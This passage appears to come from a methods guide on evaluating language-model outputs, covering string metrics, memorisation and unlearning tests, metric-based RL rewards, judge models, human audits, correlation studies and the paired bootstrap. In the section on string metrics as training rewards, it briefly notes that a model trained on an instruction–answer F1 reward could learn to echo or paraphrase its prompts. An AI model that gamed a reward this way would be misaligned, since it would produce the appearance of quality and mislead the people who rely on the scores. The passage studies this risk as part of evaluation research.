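The standard metric for text copied from a scanned page is character error rate, which is edit distance divided by the length of the reference. It rightly penalises a model for replacing the author's wording with smoother prose, but barely penalises it for correcting a spelling mistake in the original, which is also a copying error. It is too harsh when a model reads a two-column page in a different order from the reference, because edit distance counts moved text twice. For questions about a document, ANLS still gives credit for an answer with a misread letter, but gives 0 to a correct answer worded differently from the reference.

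**Recall of training text.** To test whether a model has memorised a passage, researchers can give it the opening and compare its continuation with the original. Exact match over a fixed length, such as 50 tokens, is strong evidence of copying, but a single changed word fails it. ROUGE-L and edit similarity catch near-copies; if one word in 50 differs, ROUGE-L is still 0.98. They also give unrelated text some credit for common words, so it helps to measure the longest unbroken run of matching words too. A match proves little if the continuation is easy to guess, as with a standard software licence. Running the same test on a model that never saw the passage helps to rule this out.

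Whether paraphrase matters depends on the harm. The wording matters when the concern is copying a novel, but when the concern is leaking someone's medical history, revealing the diagnosis in new words does as much damage as quoting the record, even though the string-similarity score is near zero.

**Forgetting.** Some methods train a model further so that it no longer reproduces a particular text. A common test gives the model the opening of that text and computes ROUGE-L between its continuation and the original, with a lower score taken to mean more forgetting. A paraphrase can also score low, even though it keeps the information. In the earlier example of the school shooting, the true summary had a ROUGE-L of only 0.167 because it used different words. A model trained to forget the reference could seem to have succeeded if it produced that summary or gibberish. A low score is therefore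 evidence only that the model no longer repeats the text. To test whether it has lost the information, evaluators need to ask about the content and grade the answers with a judge model or a list of aliases. They also need to ask about other subjects to check whether the model still works.

### String metrics as training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward function scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For open-ended prompts, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a separate model trained on human preferences. A string metric takes much less compute, and two studies found it surprisingly effective.

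*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often BLEU gave the higher score to whichever of two chatbot replies a person preferred. With five references per prompt, generated by other language models, BLEU agreed with people 74.2% of the time. The figure for a 27-billion-parameter reward model was 75.6% or 77.6% (the paper gives both), and always choosing the longer reply scored 65.1%. Guessing would score 50%, so length alone accounts for much of BLEU's agreement above chance, but not all of it.

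BLEU worked well only with good references. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave over 72% agreement, while one from a tiny Qwen model gave 60.9%, which was worse than choosing by length. BLEU also did badly on mathematics, where the same result can be written in many forms.

Chang and colleagues then trained three models with BLEU as the reward. These are the average scores on four tests of following instructions:

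| Model | Before | Trained to imitate the references | BLEU as reward | Reward model as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

BLEU came close to the reward model each time and beat it once. This is consistent with BLEU's poor record at grading individual texts, because the reward is only used to compare answers to the same prompt. The training prompts were also mostly writing tasks, where BLEU had agreed relatively well with the reward models.

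Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, use token F1 in a less direct way. A small model reads an answer and guesses the instruction that produced it. The reward is the F1 between the guessed instruction and the real one, on the reasoning that an off-topic answer leads to a wrong guess. They tested several ways of comparing the two instructions by how often the reward picked the best of four answers, where guessing gives 25%:

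| Comparison of the two instructions | Best answer picked |
|---|---|
| Token F1 | 37.4% |
| BERTScore | 36.1% |
| ROUGE-L | 35.2% |
| BLEU | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-32B as a judge | 31.8% |
| Embedding similarity | 27.7% |

Embedding similarity turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how close the lists are. After reading examples, Wang and colleagues suggest that it fails on instructions because they are short and depend on exact details. "New York City" and "Los Angeles" have similar embeddings but no words in common. A request for three causes of the French Revolution is close in meaning to a request for an overview that concentrates on the causes, but they require different answers, and Wang and colleagues' versions of the two requests have an F1 of only 0.53.

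F1 convincingly beat embedding similarity, by almost 10 points. Its 1.3-point lead over BERTScore is too small to be convincing, especially since BERTScore was slightly ahead with one of the four models tested. These results are for pairs of instructions, so they don't show that F1 is better than embeddings for comparing answers with references.

Wang and colleagues also tried the simplest version of the reward, the F1 between the instruction and the answer itself. Using it to choose the best of 16 answers to a set of general-interest prompts lowered average quality from 30.0 to 24.7, while the guessed-instruction method raised it to 31.5. An answer that only repeats the instruction gets a perfect F1, so a model trained on this reward could learn to echo its prompts.

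One test checked whether training with the guessed-instruction reward had also encouraged echoing the prompt. The share of answers that repeated the whole prompt word for word fell from 5.3% to 2.3%, but the share that paraphrased it stayed at about 35%. A string metric would have detected the fall in exact repetition but missed the continued paraphrasing.

### Combining rules, a judge and a human audit

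Short factual answers can be graded with both methods. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) grades its search questions by exact match first and calls a judge only when exact match fails. This works because exact match rarely accepts a wrong answer. In the earlier test of four instruction-following models, it accepted one of 239 wrong answers. This order also prevents the judge from rejecting an answer that matches the reference exactly.

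Containment is too lenient to be the only basis for accepting an answer, since it passes "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" when the reference is "Edward Hopper". Dates and numbers can be compared using rules for their type, and the clean-up must not delete decimal points or minus signs. For code, running tests should come before using either a string metric or a judge model.

Every answer that fails the rule goes to the judge, with the question and all the references. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), which labels answers to test uncertainty measures, tells its judge to accept an answer equivalent to any of the references. The judge's exact version and prompt should stay fixed for the whole comparison. For lists, a string metric can first be used to pair the items, so that two ten-item lists need ten calls to the judge instead of 100. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran paired items by ROUGE-1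 and got 99.7% of the pairs right.

A second judge can catch some of the remaining errors. Badshah and Sajjad use two judges and call a third only when the first two disagree. The verdict always matches a majority vote of all three, but most answers need only two calls. On the three datasets in the table above, this raised kappa to between 0.91 and 0.99.

The last step is for a person to check a random sample of the judge's acceptances and rejections. Suppose that exact match accepts 400 of 1,000 answers and the judge accepts 300 of the other 600, for a score of 70%. If the person finds that 4% of the sampled answers the judge accepted are wrong and 8% of those it rejected are right, the better estimate is 400 + 288 + 24 = 712 right answers, or 71.2%.

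The audit has to cover each method separately, because the combined procedure can favour methods that give terse answers. Suppose two methods are both right 80% of the time. One gives bare answers that match the reference whenever they are right, and the other writes sentences, so nearly all its answers go to the judge. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* rejected 15% of right answers and accepted about 3% of wrong ones. At those error rates, the method that writes sentences would score about 69%, and the terse one at least 80%. If the audit finds a gap like this, asking both methods for bare answers or sending every output to the judge would make the comparison fairer.

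## Testing a metric against human labels and reporting a ranking

Researchers can test any metric, not only a judge model, against a small set of human labels. They usually report the result as a single correlation coefficient, which depends on whether they compare whole methods or individual answers and on which methods they include. One coefficient therefore can't show that a metric suits a particular purpose.

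### Agreement across models and across answers

*CUS-QA* is a set of questions about facts that are well known in Czechia, Slovakia or Ukraine but little known elsewhere, such as the name of a particular ruined castle. Five language models answered the text questions, in the local language and in English. Two native speakers judged each answer, which counted as correct only if both accepted it. These are the correlations with the human verdicts:

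| Metric | Text questions, across models | Text questions, across answers | Image questions, across models | Image questions, across answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| BLEURT | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as a judge | 0.95 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

The figures across models are Spearman correlations, and those across answers are Pearson correlations with right and wrong coded as 1 and 0, so the two kinds aren't strictly comparable. The gap is real all the same. Errors on individual answers can cancel out when researchers average over hundreds of them, as the judge's verdicts on the English questions about Slovakia show. These are rounded counts per 100 answers:

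| Model | Right, according to people | Right answers the judge rejected | Wrong answers the judge accepted | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45 | 4 | 7 | 48 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 33 | 5 | 6 | 34 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 31 | 10 | 9 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25 | 5 | 6 | 26 |
| Mistral 7B | 21 | 5 | 5 | 21 |

The judge ranked the five models in the same order as people did, although it misjudged 19 of every 100 EuroLLM answers. EuroLLM's score was right only because the judge made about as many errors in its favour as against it. That balance might not hold for another model, and it doesn't help someone who wants to know which of EuroLLM's answers to trust.

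The correlations across models are also based on very little data. The 0.87 for chrF is an average of six correlations, one for each combination of country and language, all over the same five models. With five models and no ties, a Spearman correlation moves in steps of 0.1, and swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers it from 1.0 to 0.9. A metric that ranked the models at random would reach 0.7 or more in any one of the six correlations about 12% of the time.

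The judge scored 1.0 in five of the six cases and 0.7 in the sixth, English questions about Ukraine, where chrF scored 0.8. The two annotators agreed least on those questions (a kappa of 0.78, against 0.84 to 0.91 in the other five cases), so noisy labels may partly explain the judge's lower score. The evidence for the judge's lead over chrF is much stronger across individual answers, where each correlation covers hundreds of answers per model.

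Agreement can also be higher on individual outputs than on whole systems. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) collected summaries of 100 news articles from 25 systems. For the 11 systems that copy sentences from the article, they tested MoverScore, which compares a language model's representations of words. Its correlation with human scores was 0.74 among summaries of the same article but 0.05 among the systems' averages. This can happen when different systems do well on different articles. The metric's scores match human judgments within each article, but the systems' averages are so close that a slight bias in the metric determines their order.

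How to test a metric against human labels depends on what the metric is for. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) recommends measuring agreement with the labels across systems when the metric will be used to choose a system, agreement within each document when it will be used to choose the best of several candidate summaries, and classification accuracy when it will be used to catch faulty summaries.

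### Very good and very bad systems

One system that is far worse than the rest can produce a high Pearson correlation, as method D did in the invented table of four methods. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, measured the effect on data from the 2019 WMT translation contest by recalculating the correlations without the outlying systems:

| Translation direction | Metric | All systems | Without outliers |
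|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English to German | YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| English to German | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English to Kazakh | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| English to Kazakh | chrF | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Gujarati to English | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |

YiSi-2 compares a translation with the source text instead of a reference. Its 0.92 correlation with human scores for English to German came entirely from two of the 22 systems, and its scores for the other 20 had no relation to quality. BLEU also looked nearly as good as YiSi-1 across all 22 systems, but removing two of them revealed a clear difference.

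Mathur and colleagues find outliers with a rule based on medians, because an extreme score shifts a median much less than it shifts a mean. For a system with human score s:

MAD = 1.483 × the median distance of the systems' scores from their median

z = (s − median) / MAD

A system is an outlier if its z is above 2.5 or below −2.5. The four invented methods had human acceptance rates of 80%, 70%, 60% and 20%. The median rate is 65%, and the distances from it are 15, 5, 5 and 45 points. The median distance is 10, and scaling it by 1.48 gives a MAD of 14.8. Method D has a z of −45/14.8, or −3.0, so it is an outlier. The other three have z values between about −1 and 1.

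The rule identifies outliers from the human scores alone, because discarding a system that stands out only because the metric badly misjudges it would hide the metric's worst error. The rule can still remove a misjudged system. In the Gujarati-to-English data, most metrics scored the outlier too high, so removing it made them look better than they were. It is therefore best to report the correlation both with and without outliers.

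### Systems that are close in quality

Researchers usually compare a new method with the best existing one, and the two tend to be close. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, surveyed recent papers and found that the average reported improvement on a standard news dataset was 0.5 points of ROUGE-1. They then tested how well ROUGE-1 agreed with people on pairs of systems no further apart than that. The measure is Kendall correlation, and the two sets of human judgements cover 16 and 25 systems:

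| Human judgements | All pairs of systems | Pairs within 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| REALSumm | 0.73 | 0.00 |

Ignoring ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.08 means the metric orders 54% of the pairs correctly, barely better than chance. Most of ROUGE's agreement with people came from pairs that were far apart. BERTScore had the same weakness. Its correlation on SummEval fell from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 over the closest fifth.

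These estimates are rough. SummEval's 16 systems form 120 pairs, and only about 24 of those were within 0.5 points. The human rankings were also unstable because people judged only 100 articles per system. The metric's ranking may have been correct in some of the disagreements. Deutsch and colleagues say the data may not support firm conclusions. Even over all pairs, the 95% interval for ROUGE-2 on SummEval ran from −0.09 to 0.84.

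They also suggest using the metric to score the full test set, here 11,490 articles, instead of only the articles that people judged, as researchers usually do. This takes almost no extra effort, and on average it narrowed the intervals for the correlations by 51% on SummEval and 16% on REALSumm.

Bhandari and colleagues, who produced the REALSumm judgements, looked at the best systems instead of the closest pairs. With all types of system mixed together, every metric's correlation with human judgements fell as they narrowed the comparison to the top few systems, and some correlations became negative. But when they narrowed the comparison within each type, ROUGE-2 stayed highly correlated among the 14 systems that write new sentences, and ROUGE's correlation rose among the 11 that copy sentences. They ran no significance tests on these results because there were so few systems.

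When a metric is compared with human judgments on only a few systems, the correlation can take almost any value. For German-to-English translation, Mathur and colleagues found that BLEU's correlation with human judgments was 1 on the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 on those ranked first to fourth, although the two groups share three systems. They found that metrics did not consistently do worse on better systems, and suggest that correlations are low in small groups because the systems are too close in quality to separate.

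Under either explanation, a small lead is weak evidence that a new method is better. How large the gap must be to be reliable depends on the task and the metric. The five-point gap for one-line Python programs is one example.

### Noise in human judgements and bias in metrics

Human studies can also be wrong, because a small sample makes their results noisy. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) compares this noise with the bias in a metric.

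If method A is right 75% of the time and method B 70%, a human study with 100 separate answers from each would put B ahead about one time in five by chance. A metric biased by 2 points towards B would show an average gap of 3 points instead of 5, but with 5,000 answers from each method, it would put B ahead less than once in 1,000 tries. If the bias were 6 points, the metric would put B ahead 87% of the time, and scoring more answers would make that wrong ranking even more likely.

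Wei and Jia estimated both kinds of error from human ratings of 261 translation systems and 17 summarisation systems. They simulated repeated studies by resampling the ratings, and counted how often each method of evaluation disagreed with a human study about which of two systems was better:

| Evaluation | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Another human study of the same size | 6.5% | 6.7% |
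| BERTScore | 10.2% | 33.0% |
| chrF | 12.4% | not tested |
| BLEU | 14.1% | not tested |
| ROUGE-4 | not tested | 29.6% |

Nearly all of the metrics' error was bias. For translation, the bias was small enough that BERTScore ranked pairs of systems about as accurately as a human study with 600 judgements per system. For summaries, the best metrics misranked almost three in ten pairs, so the argument for trusting a metric over people is much weaker.

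Human studies need many judgements when systems are close in quality. Wei and Jia calculate that detecting a 1-point difference on a 100-point scale with about 90% accuracy would take at least 10,000 judgements, even if annotators made no errors. The top five Chinese-to-English systems in the 2019 contest were within 3 points of one another.

The calculation assumes that human ratings are unbiased, but the translation ratings came partly from crowdworkers, and Wei and Jia note that professional linguists score translations differently. BERTScore scores differed significantly in over half of the pairs where human ratings did not, but this doesn't prove that BERTScore was right, because a precise metric can still be biased. Anyone who relies on a metric to separate close systems needs human labels to show that the metric's bias is smaller than the gap between the systems.

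### Drawing and labelling a sample

Testing a metric on deliberate errors is a cheap first check before paying for labels. Dai and colleagues describe a study by Ernst and colleagues in which several metrics correlated well with human ratings of fluency and factual consistency in summaries. But the metrics failed to detect summaries in which every verb was in its dictionary form or every person's name was wrong. Good summaries tend to be good in several ways, so a metric that measures only one quality can correlate with ratings of another. For short answers, the equivalent test is to change a digit, swap a name or add "not" to correct answers and see whether their scores fall.

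The labelled sample should use the same questions for every method. With four methods, 100 randomly drawn questions give 400 answers. Labelling only answers on which two metrics disagree finds errors faster, but it exaggerates how common errors are unless the analysis weights each answer to account for its chance of selection.

Annotators shouldn't know which method produced an answer or what score the metric gave it, and they should see the answers in random order. At least two people should label each answer independently, with a third to settle disagreements. The paper should report kappa for the independent labels, because if people can't reproduce the labels, a metric can't be expected to match them.

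The labeling instructions have to define a correct answer, because the definition can change the result. In *CUS-QA*, an answer could count as correct despite minor false details. Under a stricter definition, which also required the whole answer to be true and relevant, chrF's correlation with the human labels on text questions rose from 0.87 to 0.92 across models but fell from 0.59 to 0.57 across answers.

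Showing annotators the reference can also affect the test. Dai and colleagues cite evidence that metrics based on a reference summary agree better with the judgements of people who have seen that reference, and can correlate negatively with the judgements of people who haven't. Bhandari and colleagues' annotators checked which facts from the reference appeared in each summary, which may favour ROUGE for the same reason. For factual questions, annotators usually need the reference, but they should be allowed to accept a correct answer that it omits.

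### Errors that differ between methods

Agreement over the whole sample can hide a bias towards one method, so it needs to be calculated for each method separately. For a metric that gives right-or-wrong verdicts, the useful figures are the share of right answers it rejects and the share of wrong ones it accepts. In the Slovak example, the judge rejected about a third of EuroLLM's right answers but only a tenth of Llama 3.3's. The judge was also Llama 3.3, so it could have favoured its own answers, though EuroLLM's answers may have been harder to grade.

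With 100 answers per method, only large differences will be detectable. If 70 of a method's answers are right and the metric rejects 20% of those 70, the 95% interval for that rate extends about 9 percentage points either way.

For metrics with a continuous score, von Däniken and colleagues offer a more general measure. They pool the outputs of all systems and fit one curve that converts metric scores to human ratings. Then they calculate, for each system:

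deviation = average rating predicted by the curve − average rating people gave

A positive deviation means that the metric overrates the system. Two systems swap ranks when the difference between their deviations is larger than the gap between their human scores. People scored the translation system Lan-BridgeMT 0.21 points above GPT-4, but the trained metric XCOMET underrated Lan-BridgeMT by 0.82 and GPT-4 by 0.49. That difference of 0.33 exceeded the 0.21 gap, so XCOMET ranked GPT-4 above Lan-BridgeMT.

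If the methods' right answers differ in average score, the most likely causes are answer length and format. Comparing the methods' average scores among right answers of similar length tests the effect of length. If the difference disappears, length probably explains it. Reading the right answers with the lowest scores will reveal other causes, such as a date format or an opening phrase that only one method uses.

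The labels can also correct each method's score, as in the audit of a judge's verdicts. For a continuous score, the evaluator takes the metric's average over all answers and adds the average of the human score minus the metric score on the labelled answers. This takes fewer labels when the metric correlates more strongly with human scores on individual answers. If that correlation is r, the best version of this correction makes each label worth up to 1/(1 − r²) labels used alone. At the correlations in *CUS-QA*, 100 labels would be worth about 270 with the judge and 155 with chrF.

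### Resampling questions in pairs

The labels help to detect bias, but a lead can also come from the luck of which questions were in the test. Paired resampling, also called the paired bootstrap, estimates how much that luck matters:

1. From a test of n questions, draw n at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Average each method's scores on the drawn questions and record the difference between the two averages.
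3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the differences.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

If the confidence interval for the difference between two methods' scores includes zero, the test hasn't established which method is better. The two methods' scores for each question must stay paired, because hard questions lower both and easy ones raise both. Treating the scores as unrelated usually makes the interval too wide.

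Suppose that method A has an average F1 of 62.0 on 500 questions and method B has 60.5. To keep the arithmetic short, every difference on a single question in this invented example is 0, 50 or 100 points:

| Result | Questions | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| A ahead by 100 | 20 | +2,000 |
| A ahead by 50 | 45 | +2,250 |
| Equal | 382 | 0 |
| B ahead by 50 | 36 | −1,800 |
| B ahead by 100 | 17 | −1,700 |
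| Total | 500 | +750 |

A's lead is 750/500, or 1.5 points. The differences have a standard deviation of 33.8, so the standard error of the lead is 33.8/√500, or 1.5. Resampling would give an interval of about −1.5 to 4.5, with B ahead in about one resample in six. The lead fails the test because the interval includes zero. If the lead and standard deviation stayed the same, about 2,000 questions would be needed to exclude zero.

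If several questions are about the same document or conversation, the program should draw whole documents or conversations, because answers about the same text tend to be right or wrong together. The interval doesn't cover variation between runs, so a method that gives different answers each time needs several runs, as does a training method whose results depend on the random starting point.

With many methods, some differences will pass the test by chance. Ten methods form 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would have an interval that excluded zero. A stricter interval, such as 99.9%, reduces that risk.

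Resampling can't detect bias, so an interval may exclude zero only because the metric penalises one method's style.

### A second metric and the final report

A second metric can expose such a bias if it works differently from the first. For short answers, ROUGE-L would be a poor check on F1 because the two give nearly the same averages. Containment or a judge model would be better.

Suppose that annotators label both methods' answers to 100 of the 500 questions:

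| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people accepted | 70 | 74 |
| Average F1 of the accepted answers | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Average length of the accepted answers | 3 words | 6 words |

B's right answers score 5 points lower than A's, and they are twice as long. If they scored the same as A's, B's average F1 would rise by about 0.74 × 5, or 3.7 points, which is more than A's whole lead. A judge model then grades all 500 questions and accepts 71.0% of A's answers and 73.4% of B's. A third method, C, scores 48.3 on F1 and 55.0% with the judge. A paper could report the comparisons like this, with 95% intervals in brackets:

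| Comparison | Lead on F1 | Lead with the judge | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.5 (−1.5 to 4.5) | −2.4 (−5.9 to 1.1) | order not established |
| A over C | 13.7 (9.9 to 17.5) | 16.0 (11.6 to 20.4) | A is better |
| B over C | 12.2 (8.3 to 16.1) | 18.4 (14.0 to 22.8) | B is better |

The summary should report that A and B both beat C, and that the test doesn't distinguish A from B. It shouldn't call A "the best method" just for having the highest F1. It also shouldn't average F1 and the judge's score to pick a winner, since that would only replace one arbitrary order with another.

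Researchers should choose the main metric before anyone sees the results. The paper should explain the choice and report how well the metric agrees with the human labels for each method. It should also include the results from any other metrics the researchers tried, even those that reverse the ranking. Researchers should publish the human labels along with the outputs.

Sometimes two metrics rank systems A and B in opposite orders, and the intervals for both differences exclude zero. Testing more questions won't resolve the disagreement, because the metrics measure different things. If the labels show that A's answers match the reference wording more closely but more of B's are right, the paper should report both findings so that readers can choose A if they need a fixed format or B if they need correct answers.
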